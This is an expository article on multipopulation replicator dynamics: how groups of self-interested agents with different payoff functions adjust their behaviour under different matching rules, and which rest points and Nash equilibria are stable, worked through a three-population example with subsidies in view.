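# Multipopulation replicator dynamics: how groups of selfish agents with different payoff functions adapt, and which equilibria are stable

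## Selfish agents with different goals: the game theory needed

Multipopulation replicator dynamics is a mathematical model of how behaviour changes among large groups of self-interested agents when the groups value outcomes differently. The agents may be animals, people, firms or computer programs. When two agents meet, each receives a payoff that depends on what both do. Within each group, actions with above-average payoffs become more common and those with below-average payoffs become rarer. The model belongs to evolutionary game theory, which biologists founded in the 1970s and economists and engineers later adopted.

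Morimoto, Kanazawa and Ushio (2013), in *Game Theoretic Approach to the Stabilization of Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems Using Subsidy*, consider large computing systems such as the internet, where many selfish agents have different goals. They divide the agents into populations, each with its own payoff function that all its members share. Such a system generally has several equilibria, and the desirable one may not be stable. They propose subsidies to stabilize it. To choose a remedy, we first need to know which equilibria the populations have and which are stable.

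### Games, best replies and equilibrium

A game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns every player a payoff for each combination of actions. Payoffs usually represent profit or utility in economics and the expected number of surviving offspring in biology (Weibull, *Evolutionary Game Theory*, 1995). The payoffs of a two-player game can be written in a table called the payoff matrix. The matrix below shows the Prisoner's Dilemma with Weibull's numbers. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

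| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Row player defects** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the column player defects, the row player earns 3 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns more in both cases, so it is a dominant action. The column player is in the same position, so both defect and earn 3 each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 4 each.

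A best reply is an action that no alternative beats, given what the other players do. A dominant action is a best reply to anything the others might do. In most games the best reply depends on what the opponent does, and sometimes no pair of fixed actions are best replies to each other. In Matching Pennies, two children each show one side of a coin; one child wins if the sides match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side.

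That game does have a solution in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its payoff is the average payoff over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If each child shows heads with probability one half, neither can do better by changing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixing does not help. Against an opponent who cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 4q on average and defecting earns 5q + 3(1 − q), which is 3 + 2q. Defecting therefore earns 3 − 2q more than cooperating, which is always at least 1.

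A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one if players may mix. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the only one in Matching Pennies is for both players to mix half and half.

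The two equilibria differ in what a player loses by deviating. A defector who switches to cooperating while the opponent still defects drops from 3 to 0. An equilibrium is called strict when any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. In Matching Pennies, a child who abandons the even mixture loses nothing, because heads and tails earn the same against an opponent who mixes evenly. In any equilibrium, a player who mixes must find at least two actions equally good, and so could switch to either one without lowering their payoff. A strict equilibrium is therefore always pure, meaning that each player uses a single action.

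The definition of Nash equilibrium doesn't specify how players reach one, or which one they reach if the game has several. In his foreword to Weibull's book, the economist Ken Binmore recalls that game theorists first tried to narrow the choice by demanding ever more refined kinds of rationality. They proposed so many refinements that almost any Nash equilibrium could be justified by one of them. Evolutionary game theorists instead study the process of adjustment and where it leads.

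### Populations, selfishness and heterogeneity

Classical game theory studies fully rational players who know every detail of the game and play it once, whereas evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members play the game repeatedly, each using one action at a time. The share of a population using each action then takes the place of a probability. If 70 percent of population k cooperates and 30 percent defects, its population state x^k is (0.7, 0.3). This is mathematically the same as a mixed strategy, although no individual has to randomise. A population is mixed when different members use different actions.

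A selfish agent here is one that responds only to its own payoff. It gives no weight to how its choice affects the payoffs of its opponent, its population or all agents combined. This implies nothing about its motives, since a payoff function can represent anything the agent values, including the welfare of others. Selfish agents also don't need much intelligence. In the model of Morimoto and colleagues, agents don't know which population an opponent comes from, and they shift towards actions that have given them higher payoffs.

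"Heterogeneous" means that payoff functions differ between populations. Agents in the model copy only members of their own population, who value any given outcome as they do, even if they currently act differently. An agent can therefore benefit from copying a member who gets a higher payoff. Copying an agent from another population would make little sense, because the two may disagree about whether an action is worthwhile even when both are taking it. The model also assumes that agents never change population and that their values stay constant over the period it covers.

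In a numerical example from Morimoto and colleagues, three populations with different payoffs make up 20, 30 and 50 percent of all agents. Each agent chooses between two actions, A and B, and meets an opponent drawn at random from all three populations.

| Payoff to a member of | A against A | A against B | B against A | B against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 (20%) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Population 2 (30%) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
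| Population 3 (50%) | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that population 1 has settled on B and population 3 on A, their dominant strategies. Members of population 2 do best by matching their opponent, so their best reply depends on what all agents are doing, and they make up 30 percent of those agents themselves. If population 2 also uses A, 80 percent of all agents use A. A member of population 2 then earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 with A and 2.4 with B, so it has no reason to switch. If population 2 uses B, only half of all agents use A. Its members then earn 3.0 with B and 2.0 with A, so again they have no reason to switch.

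Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, but every agent earns more in the one where population 2 uses B. Members of population 2 earn 3.0 there instead of 2.6, and members of populations 1 and 3 earn 3.5 instead of 3.2. Even so, no agent in the other equilibrium can gain by changing strategy alone.

### What it means for a state to be stable

A rest point is a state in which the replicator equation, the rule by which the shares change, produces no change. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. For example, when everybody in a single population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates, any agent could raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by defecting, so this is not a Nash equilibrium. It is still a rest point because agents copy only actions they see others using, and nobody is defecting. Once a few defectors appear, they earn more than the cooperators, and defection spreads. Morimoto and colleagues use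 this case to show how a desirable rest point can be unstable.

A rest point is like a ball sitting still on a surface with so much friction that the ball never overshoots. At the bottom of a bowl, the ball returns after a small push, and a rest point with this property is asymptotically stable. On a level table, the ball stays where the push leaves it, close to its old place, which corresponds to neutral stability. On top of a dome, the slightest push sends the ball away for good, so the rest point is unstable.

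*Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) defines asymptotic stability using two conditions. A rest point is stable if, for any chosen distance, however small, the state stays within that distance of the point whenever it starts close enough. A rest point is attracting if all states that start near it approach it in the long run. Asymptotic stability requires both, because a state that starts near a point that is only attracting might move far away before returning. Neutral stability requires only the first condition.

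The difference matters in practice because no model captures every influence on behaviour, such as agents' mistakes and occasional experiments. If a bowl is tilted very slightly, a ball inside it comes to rest near its old spot, but a ball on a flat table tilted by the same amount rolls off. Weibull prefers to base predictions on asymptotic stability because arbitrarily small changes to the dynamics can destroy the weaker property.

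When there are several stable equilibria, the starting state determines where the populations end up, just as a ball on a surface with several bowls settles in one that depends on where it starts. The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of all starting states that lead to it. A diagram in *Two interacting populations with self-interactions and incompatible preferences, playing snowdrift games* shows each basin in a different colour, so a reader can pick any initial mix of behaviour in the two populations and see where it ends up. The analogy is limited because a ball always rolls downhill, whereas a population state may have no downhill direction and can cycle.

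### Where the model came from

Nash had already thought of his equilibrium in terms of populations. *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005) quotes a passage from Nash's doctoral thesis on a "mass action" interpretation. In this interpretation, each player's position has its own large population, whose members do not need to know the game fully and merely accumulate experience. The passage stayed unpublished for decades, and biologists reached the population view in a different way.

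Animals of the same species rarely fight to the death. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The accepted explanation was that such restraint benefits the species. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) doubted that selection between groups was strong enough to explain this and asked whether restraint benefits the individual. They programmed five fighting styles and simulated 2,000 contests for each possible pairing, awarding 60 points for a win and deducting 100 for a serious injury. In a population of Hawks, which always fight dangerously, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a Mouse, which retreats as soon as its opponent turns dangerous, averaged +19.5. Selection would therefore reduce the number of Hawks.

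This work introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a strategy that no rare alternative can outperform once most of a population uses it. If an alternative does equally well against the common strategy, the formal definition also requires the common strategy to earn more against the alternative than the alternative earns against itself. Maynard Smith and Price counted their Retaliator, which fights dangerously only when provoked, as evolutionarily stable, but it narrowly fails their own formal definition. Mouse and Retaliator both average 29.0 whether the opponent is a Mouse or a Retaliator, so the payoffs would neither remove Mice from a population of Retaliators nor favor them, and Mice could spread by drift.

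An evolutionarily stable strategy can resist invaders, but its definition doesn't describe how a population changes over time. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) gave an equation for this change in a single population. Individuals may switch to strategies that are doing well, or successful individuals may leave more offspring that behave as they do. Taylor and Jonker also insisted that an equilibrium is of interest only if the population returns to it after a disturbance, because in real life something will almost certainly disturb it. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, the equation was named the "replicator equation" in a 1983 paper by Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund, and the same mathematics had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks.

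All of this concerned a single population with a single payoff function. In 1979, Taylor considered two types of player in *Evolutionarily stable strategies with two types of player*. Each type had its own strategies, and the success of any strategy could depend on the mix of behaviour in both types. He applied this to mate desertion, with males and females as the two types. Weibull credits Taylor with the most common form of the equation for several populations, while Gaunersdorfer, Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989), in *The Dynamics of Asymmetric Games*, credit the two-population dynamics to Schuster and Sigmund in 1981. Schuster, Sigmund and Hofbauer (1981) also analysed contests between two animal populations in *Selfregulation of behaviour in animal societies*. In the next part of the series, Schuster, Sigmund and colleagues (1981) classified the possible motions when animals also meet members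 of their own population.

Gaunersdorfer and colleagues accept separate populations as a model of conflicts in which an individual never changes sides, such as those between predator and prey or host and parasite. They consider the model much less suitable for the owner of a territory and an intruder, since the same animal is sometimes one and sometimes the other. Human groups with lasting differences in preference are closer to predator and prey. Even so, most applications of multipopulation models remained biological until at least 2010, according to *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* (2010), which extended them to social groups that differ in power as well as in what they want.

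## The replicator equation for several populations, and who meets whom

In Taylor and Jonker's equation for a single population, an action spreads when it pays more than the population's average. The version for several populations has one such equation for each action in each population:

dx_i^k/dt = x_i^k (u_i^k − ū^k)

Here x_i^k is the share of population k that uses action i, and the left-hand side is the rate at which this share changes. The payoff u_i^k is what a member of population k currently gets from action i, and ū^k is the average payoff in population k, the sum of x_j^k u_j^k over all actions j.

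In the three-population example of Morimoto and colleagues, suppose that population 1 uses only B, population 3 uses only A, and population 2 is evenly split. Then 65 percent of all agents use A. A member of population 2 earns 2.3 with A and 2.7 with B, and the average in its population is 2.5. The share of A in population 2 therefore changes at a rate of 0.5 × (2.3 − 2.5) = −0.1, so it falls by about one percentage point in the first tenth of a time unit. The length of a time unit depends on how often agents reconsider their choice.

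### How copying leads to the equation

Zusai (2017), in *Nonaggregable evolutionary dynamics under payoff heterogeneity*, lists several copying rules that produce the replicator equation. In one of them, an agent occasionally picks a random member of its own population and compares payoffs. If the other agent's action has a higher payoff, the first agent adopts it with a probability proportional to the gain. Otherwise it keeps its current action.

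Consider the traffic between actions i and j within population k. A switch requires a user of one action to pick a user of the other, and such meetings occur at a rate proportional to x_i^k x_j^k. If i pays more, agents move from j to i at the rate x_i^k x_j^k (u_i^k − u_j^k), and nobody moves the other way. If j pays more, agents leave i, and the same expression gives the change in i's share, now with a negative sign. Adding up the traffic with all other actions gives

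dx_i^k/dt = x_i^k Σ_j x_j^k (u_i^k − u_j^k) = x_i^k (u_i^k − ū^k)

The last step holds because the shares x_j^k add up to 1 and the weighted sum of the payoffs u_j^k is the average. No agent has to know this average, even though it appears in the equation.

Agents can use even less information. *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games* (Benaïm and Weibull, 2003) analyses a rule in which an agent draws an aspiration level at random from a fixed interval. If its payoff falls short, it copies a random member of its population without checking how well that member is doing. Agents using poor actions are dissatisfied more often and so more likely to abandon them, which again yields the replicator equation, up to a change in speed. An agent following this rule doesn't need to know the game or even its own list of possible actions. Some rules by which a single agent learns from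 its own past payoffs also lead to the equation.

### What follows from the equation

With only two actions, A and B, a single number x describes a population: the share that uses A. The average payoff is x u_A + (1 − x) u_B, so A exceeds the average by (1 − x)(u_A − u_B), and the equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_A − u_B)

The payoff difference determines the direction of change. The factor x(1 − x) reflects how often agents using different actions observe each other. It is 0.25 when the population is evenly split and about 0.01 when 99 percent use the same action, so for a given payoff difference, a nearly uniform population changes about 25 times more slowly than an evenly split one.

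If nobody in a population uses an action, x_i^k stays zero, however high the action's payoff would be. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, lists this among the essential assumptions of the model and interprets it biologically as the absence of mutations. He also assumes that the difference between the growth rates of two actions in the same population equals the difference between their payoffs. If A's payoff is always 1 higher than B's, the ratio of A users to B users grows by a factor of about 2.7 per time unit. If 1 percent of the population starts with A and the rest with B, the population reaches an even split after about 4.6 time units.

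Morimoto and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to a column of a payoff matrix does not change the equation. A column contains the payoffs against one particular action of the opponent, so the constant changes every action's payoff and the average payoff by the same amount. Adding or subtracting constants often makes a game easier to read. In population 2 of their example, subtracting 2 from the payoffs against A and 1 from those against B leaves a payoff of 1 when both agents use A, 3 when both use B, and 0 when they use different actions. If a share y of all agents uses A, the advantage of A over B is 4y − 3 both before and after the subtraction.

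However, the same operation can change which outcome is best for the agents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Weibull's numbers, subtracting 4 from the payoffs against a cooperator lowers the payoff for mutual cooperation to 0, while the payoff for mutual defection stays at 3. This removes the dilemma, but the population moves exactly as before. The equation depends only on payoff differences between an agent's own actions, so we can't use it to determine whether the equilibrium a population reaches is good or bad for its members.

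### Three matching rules

The payoffs u_i^k depend on whom the agents meet. Let a_ij^k be the payoff to a member of population k who uses action i against an opponent using action j.

Under role-separated matching, individuals meet only members of other populations. Hofbauer's favourite example is Richard Dawkins's "battle of the sexes", a conflict over the burden of raising offspring. Males are either faithful or philandering, and females are either "coy", insisting on a long courtship, or "fast". Whether a male does better by philandering depends only on the proportion of females that are coy. Other males affect his payoff only indirectly, by changing how females behave over time.

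Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019), in *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics Through Mutation*, state the equation for any number of populations under this rule. An action's payoff then depends on the states of the other populations, but not on the state of its own population or the size of any population. They mention hosts and parasites as an application. They also note that each population responds only to its own payoffs and needs no information about the others' payoffs, behaviour or even existence.

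Under aggregate matching, an agent meets anyone at random, including members of its own population. Its payoff depends on the total shares y_j = Σ_k v^k x_j^k, where v^k is the fraction of all agents who belong to population k. Sandholm (2015), *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, includes the example of commuters choosing a route. Commuters don't meet in pairs, but they fit this rule because the delay on a road depends on how many drivers use it, whichever population they belong to. Different populations may still value the lost time differently. Delays usually stay almost constant until a road becomes congested and then rise quickly, so payoffs can be nonlinear functions of the total shares.

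Coupled matching gives weight 1 − κ to encounters within an agent's own population and weight κ to encounters with the other population. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, illustrate it with traders at a fair who bargain with both fellow villagers and visitors. Here κ is the fraction of traders who come from elsewhere. Animals that compete for food with both their own species and another are matched similarly.

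An agent under coupled matching uses the same action in both kinds of encounter. Benndorf and colleagues give several reasons why this can be realistic. Agents may be unable to tell which group an opponent belongs to, for instance when the groups differ in religious or political views. A firm can't change its management structure depending on whom it is dealing with. Even an agent that could treat the groups differently may want to keep a single reputation or save mental effort.

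The table gives the payoff of action i in population 1 when there are two populations. The last two columns show an example in which 90 percent of population 1 and 50 percent of population 2 use A. The populations are the same size, and the advantage of using A for members of population 1 is 4q − 3, where q is the share of A among the opponents they meet.

| Matching rule | Payoff of action i in population 1 | Opponents using A | Advantage of A |
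|---|---|---|---|
| Role-separated | Σ_j a_ij^1 x_j^2 | 50% | −1.00 |
| Aggregate | Σ_j a_ij^1 y_j | 70% | −0.20 |
| Coupled, κ = 0.2 | (1 − κ) Σ_j a_ij^1 x_j^1 + κ Σ_j a_ij^1 x_j^2 | 82% | +0.28 |

The agents, their payoffs and their current behaviour are the same in every row, but A spreads in population 1 only in the last row.

Coupled matching with κ = 1 is the same as role-separated matching. With κ = 0, the populations never meet and each evolves by itself. If the two populations are equally large, κ = 0.5 gives aggregate matching. If their sizes differ, a single κ can't reproduce aggregate matching, because the two populations meet outsiders at different rates. For example, if population 1 makes up 20 percent of all agents, aggregate matching has its members meet outsiders 80 percent of the time and members of population 2 meet outsiders 20 percent of the time.

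Benndorf and colleagues allow one payoff matrix for encounters within a population and another for encounters between populations, but they use the same matrix for both in their analysis of the Hawk-Dove game. The two populations also have identical payoffs, so they can differ only in behavior. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) extended the analysis to all symmetric games with two actions. *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (Zusai, 2021) gives a more general rule in which any number of groups interact and each pair of groups has its own weight. For groups in different places, the weight could depend on distance or on the cost of commuting.

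### Maynard Smith's adjusted equation

John Maynard Smith proposed a variant in which a given payoff advantage matters less to a population that is already doing well. Hofbauer writes it with a constant C for background fitness, the reproductive success that an animal has regardless of the game:

dx_i^k/dt = x_i^k (u_i^k − ū^k) / (ū^k + C)

The denominator must be positive, since otherwise the less successful actions would spread. Suppose C is zero and an action's payoff is 1 above the average in each of two populations, whose average payoffs are 2 and 10. The action then grows at a rate of 0.5 in the first population and 0.1 in the second. Under the standard equation, its growth rate would be 1 in both.

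This adjustment doesn't change the rest points or which actions are growing at any moment. A single population passes through the same states, only at a different speed. With two populations, the speeds generally change by different factors, so the populations take a different path. Under role-separated matching, this can change which equilibria are stable. Adding a constant to a column of the payoff matrix now also affects the dynamics, because it changes the average payoff in the denominator.

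Benaïm and Weibull derive both equations from the same copying rule. The rule gives the standard equation if agents draw their aspiration levels from a fixed interval. It gives the adjusted equation with C equal to zero if the interval moves and widens in proportion to the population's average payoff, as when agents aspire to some multiple of what their peers earn.

### Why an average agent can't stand in for all of them

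Tracking every population separately takes a lot of work, and an observer may know only the totals. A transport agency, for example, may count the cars on each street without knowing who is driving them. It would be convenient to replace the populations with a single one whose members have the average payoff function, and to follow only the total share y.

Aggregate matching is the most favourable case for this shortcut, because payoffs depend only on the total shares. Take two equally large populations. Members of population 1 always earn 2 more with A than with B, and members of population 2 earn 4y − 3 more with A. These are the payoffs of populations 3 and 2 in the example of Morimoto and colleagues. The total share then changes at the rate

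dy/dt = ½ x_1(1 − x_1) × 2 + ½ x_2(1 − x_2) × (4y − 3)

where x_1 and x_2 are the shares of A in the two populations.

| A in population 1 | A in population 2 | Total share y | Rate of change of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.045 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.169 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.135 |

In the first four rows, half of all agents use A, but the total share of A rises at two different speeds or stays constant. The state (1, 0), in which all of population 1 and none of population 2 use A, is an equilibrium. The state (0, 1) is a rest point but not an equilibrium, because every agent would earn more with the action that nobody in its population uses. The last two rows show that the direction of change can also differ between states with the same total.

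The error also affects the final outcome. An average agent has an advantage of 2y − 0.5 from using A, so a population of average agents would end up using only A if half of them started with it. In the actual model, when both populations start at 0.5, population 1 moves towards A and population 2 towards B, until they approach (1, 0). The total share y first rises and then falls back towards 0.5. An equation that contains only y cannot describe this, because it allows only one direction of change at each value of y.

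Differences in payoffs are only part of the reason. If A has the same advantage d in every population, its total share y changes at the rate d × (y(1 − y) − V), where V is the variance of A's share across populations, weighted by population size. The shortcut leaves out V. When each group is nearly uniform, agents who copy only within their group rarely see the other action, even if both actions are common in society as a whole.

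Zusai's 2017 paper shows that if agents with different payoff functions switch at different rates, the current total shares are normally not enough to determine how the totals will change. Agents who have more to gain from switching usually switch sooner, so they influence the totals more. We therefore also need to know which agents are using which action. The result holds for most standard models of adjustment, including those based on imitation.

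In Zusai's example of a lasting error, agents decide whether to join an activity or stay out. Joining becomes more attractive as more agents join, and agents differ in how much they value staying out. Participation of 25 percent is a stable equilibrium if the agents who join are those who value staying out least. Zusai instead starts with the 25 percent who value it most. They would gain between 1.5 and 2.4 by leaving, while the agents who should replace them would gain at most 0.56 by joining. Agents in the simulation switch at a rate equal to the cube of their gain, so those leaving switch at least 19 times as fast as those joining. Participation falls too low to recover and heads towards zero. The example shows that total participation can collapse even when it starts at its equilibrium value, although the switching rule here isn't imitation.

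Under special conditions, the total share of agents using each action is enough to determine how that share changes. *Anonymous games with binary actions* (Blonski, 1999) assumes this. As Zusai describes it, the change in the total depends only on how many agents would currently do best with each action, regardless of what they are doing now. *Evolution in Bayesian Games I* (Ely and Sandholm, 2004) derives a similar result from individual behaviour. In it, all agents reconsider at the same constant rate and then switch to the action that is best by their own payoff function. The total share of A then changes at a rate equal to the fraction of agents for whom A is best, minus y. Two societies that start with the same totals will always have the same totals, even if different agents are using each action.

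For the two populations above, this rule would keep y at 0.5 in each of the first four rows, because A is best for exactly half of all agents. The shortcut works because agents switch at the same rate however much they have to gain, which isn't true under the copying rules that lead to the replicator equation. Even when we can predict the totals, they may not be what we want to know. In Ely and Sandholm's example of an auction, we can't tell from the distribution of bids whether the item goes to the bidder who values it most.

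### What the equation assumes

The equation treats populations as infinitely large, so chance plays no role. Benaïm and Weibull consider populations of N agents each, in which one agent at a time may change its action. They prove that, over any fixed period, the probability that the populations stray from the equation's prediction by more than a given amount is at most a constant times e^(−cN) for large enough N. Doubling N squares the factor e^(−cN), for example from 0.1 to 0.01. The positive number c depends on the size of the error and the length of the period. It shrinks as the period gets longer, so the guarantee is weaker for predictions about the distant future.

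Over a long enough time, a finite population of copiers can behave quite differently from the equation, because an action that dies out by chance never returns. Benaïm and Weibull show that under the copying rules they study, each population eventually settles permanently on a single action, even if the equation predicts a lasting mixture. This can take extremely long, since the time the populations spend near an asymptotically stable state grows exponentially with their size.

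Fixed membership matters most under aggregate matching, where the sizes of the populations affect payoffs. In the original example of Morimoto and colleagues, members of population 2 prefer A only while more than 75 percent of all agents use it. If one tenth of all agents moved from population 3 to population 1 and adopted its dominant action B, the share using A would fall from 80 to 70 percent. Members of population 2 would then do better with B, and the equilibrium would no longer exist. Under role-separated matching, the same change in numbers would not change payoffs.

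Payoff functions are assumed to stay fixed, so differences between agents are permanent. Zusai compares this with a model in which agents draw new preferences from the same distribution whenever they reconsider. All agents in that model are alike in the long run, and an equation for the total share is sufficient. Two societies could have the same mix of preferences at every moment and still develop differently if each person's preferences are permanent in one society and redrawn in the other.

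The assumption that agents copy only within their own group is most restrictive when groups can observe each other. If agents could see what members of other groups do and work out their own payoff from the same action, they could escape from the state (0, 1) in the example, because each population would see its better action being used in the other. Zusai finds that equilibria are still rest points if agents observe the whole society. But the actions with the highest payoffs for a group may no longer be the ones that spread within it, and Zusai's proofs of stability depend on that connection.

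## Why there are usually several equilibria

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal cooperation is a rest point only because there are no defectors to copy. Such states are common in models with several populations, so we have to distinguish rest points from Nash equilibria before counting equilibria.

### Rest points and Nash equilibria

At a rest point, every action in use earns its population's average payoff, since otherwise its share would be rising or falling. A Nash equilibrium also requires that no unused action earns more than this average. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point. A rest point is also a Nash equilibrium if every population uses all of its actions, because no unused action is left that could earn more.

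Every pure state, in which each population uses a single action, is a rest point whatever the payoffs are. With two actions per population, three populations have 2³ = 8 pure states and ten populations have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Usually, most of these states are not equilibria.

Bauer and colleagues restate the known result that, under role-separated matching, a rest point that is not a Nash equilibrium is unstable. At such a point, some unused action would earn more than the average. Payoffs change continuously with the state, so the action also earns more than the average at all states close to the rest point. If a few agents adopt it, its share grows exponentially until the state is no longer close to the rest point. The argument relies only on continuous payoffs, so it also holds for aggregate and coupled matching.

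### Ten rest points, three equilibria, two of them stable

In Morimoto and colleagues' model, three populations interact under aggregate matching, so payoffs depend only on the total share y of agents who use A. In the payoff matrices below, rows are an agent's own action (A, then B) and columns are its opponent's.

| Population | Payoff matrix | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
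| 1 (20%) | (2, 1), (3, 4) | 1 + y | 4 − y | 2y − 3 |
| 2 (30%) | (3, 1), (2, 4) | 1 + 2y | 4 − 2y | 4y − 3 |
| 3 (50%) | (3, 4), (1, 2) | 4 − y | 2 − y | 2 |

Populations 1 and 3 each have a dominant action and are never indifferent, so both must be pure at a rest point. Population 2 can be mixed at a rest point only if y is exactly 0.75.

We write a state as (x_1, x_2, x_3), the shares of A in the three populations. The total share is y = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.5x_3. Population 2 can be mixed only at y = 0.75, which requires population 3 to use A, since y cannot exceed 0.5 otherwise. If population 1 uses B, then 0.3x_2 = 0.25, so x_2 = 5/6. If population 1 uses A, then 0.3x_2 = 0.05, so x_2 = 1/6. These two mixed states and the eight pure states make ten rest points.

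| State | Total share y | Populations that would gain by switching | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | not Nash |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.2 | 1 and 3 | not Nash |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 2 and 3 | not Nash |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 1, 2 and 3 | not Nash |
| (1, 0, 1) | 0.7 | 1 | not Nash |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | not Nash |
| (1, 1/6, 1) | 0.75 | 1 | not Nash |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | none | Nash, stable |
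| (0, 5/6, 1) | 0.75 | none | Nash, unstable |
| (0, 1, 1) | 0.8 | none | Nash, stable |

The seven states that are not Nash equilibria are all unstable, though the populations can take a while to leave one. At (1, 0, 1), members of population 1 would earn 1.6 more with B. If one in a million of them switches to B, it takes between eight and nine time units for B to spread to half of the population.

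The equilibria (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) are strict. A small disturbance doesn't change which action is better for any population, so the deviating actions die out and both equilibria are asymptotically stable. At (0, 5/6, 1), y is exactly 0.75, so members of population 2 are indifferent between A and B. If a few more of them use A, y rises above 0.75 and A becomes the better action, so even more of them adopt it. If a few more use B, y falls below 0.75 and B spreads instead. As long as populations 1 and 3 stay where they are, this unstable equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction.

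The boundary is harder to see when the other populations are still changing. Morimoto and colleagues simulated the model without subsidies from five starting states. Two of these states differ only in population 1, and in both, 99 percent of population 2 and 1 percent of population 3 use A. The populations end up at (0, 0, 1) if 1 percent of population 1 uses A at the start, and at (0, 1, 1) if 99 percent does. Population 1 switches to B in both cases, but in the second, enough of its members still use A while population 3 is switching to A that the share of A in population 2 falls only to about 92 percent before it recovers.

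### Why at most one population is mixed

The reason that only population 2 can be mixed applies to all games with two actions under aggregate matching. Let a_ij^k again be the payoff to a member of population k who uses action i against action j. The advantage of A changes linearly with y and is zero at the indifference threshold

θ_k = (a_BB^k − a_AB^k) / (a_AA^k − a_BA^k + a_BB^k − a_AB^k)

In the example, θ_2 is 0.75 and θ_1 is 1.5, which y cannot reach. Population 3 has no threshold, because its denominator is zero and the advantage of A is constant.

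A population can be mixed at a rest point only if its members are indifferent, which requires y to equal its threshold. All populations face the same y, so if their thresholds differ, at most one can be indifferent and all the others must be pure. Zusai similarly describes Nash equilibria in heterogeneous populations. Agents with a unique best reply must use it, and the equilibrium condition leaves only the behavior of indifferent agents undetermined.

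Masuda (2013), in *Evolution via imitation among like-minded individuals*, proves that two populations have no rest point at which both are mixed unless their payoffs satisfy an equation that amounts to θ_1 = θ_2. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions* reports the same for two groups with opposite preferences, whose thresholds θ and 1 − θ are equal only when θ = 1/2.

The argument depends on the matching rule. Under role-separated matching, the members of each population are indifferent at a particular state of the other. These two conditions don't conflict, so both populations can be mixed at once, as in Matching Pennies. Under coupled matching, the populations generally face different mixtures of opponents, so again both can be indifferent.

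With n actions, we count equations and unknowns instead of using a threshold. If a population uses s actions at a rest point, all s must earn the same payoff, which gives s − 1 equations, one for each action beyond the first. Under aggregate matching, these equations contain only the total shares y_1, …, y_n, which add up to 1, so there are n − 1 unknowns. A system with more equations than unknowns generically has no solution, meaning that exceptions require exact relations between payoffs, which an arbitrarily small change would destroy. The number of actions used beyond the first, summed over all populations, therefore generically cannot exceed n − 1.

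With two actions, the populations can use at most one extra action in total. With three actions, the limit is two, so at least eight of ten populations are pure. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, a single population has a rest point that uses all three actions. Two populations that value the outcomes differently would need four extra actions for both to be fully mixed, and Masuda notes that no such rest point exists.

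Milchtaich (2000), in *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games*, obtains a sharper result for games in which an action's payoff falls as more agents use it. At an equilibrium, the network that links each population to each of its best replies generically contains no loops. A network without loops has fewer links than nodes, which again gives the limit of n − 1. The absence of loops also means that two populations can share at most one best reply. If one mixes actions A and B, the other can mix B and C, but not A and B.

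### When thresholds coincide

Populations with different payoff functions can have equal thresholds without coincidence. Suppose that two populations of drivers choose between two routes and care only about travel time, but one population values each minute twice as much as the other. Both are indifferent when the routes take equally long, so they have the same threshold. If the routes take equally long when each carries half of all drivers, every state with that even split is a Nash equilibrium, regardless of which drivers use which route.

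The equilibria then form a continuous line instead of isolated points. None of them can be asymptotically stable, because each has other rest points arbitrarily close to it. If crowding makes a route less attractive, the populations move towards the line, but their starting point determines where on it they arrive.

For example, suppose the two populations are equally large, and the advantage of the first route is 0.5 − y for population 1 and twice that for population 2. If 20 percent of each population starts on the first route, population 2 reacts faster and accounts for most of the move to that route. The process ends with about 39 percent of population 1 and 61 percent of population 2 on the first route. If 80 percent of each population starts there, population 2 leaves faster, and the process ends with about 61 percent of population 1 and 39 percent of population 2 on the first route.

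*Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games* (Song, Duong and Han, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which members of one population earn the same payoff from both actions whatever anyone does. The share of that population playing each action never changes. The other population may settle down, but the system then reaches a different rest point for each initial state of the indifferent population.

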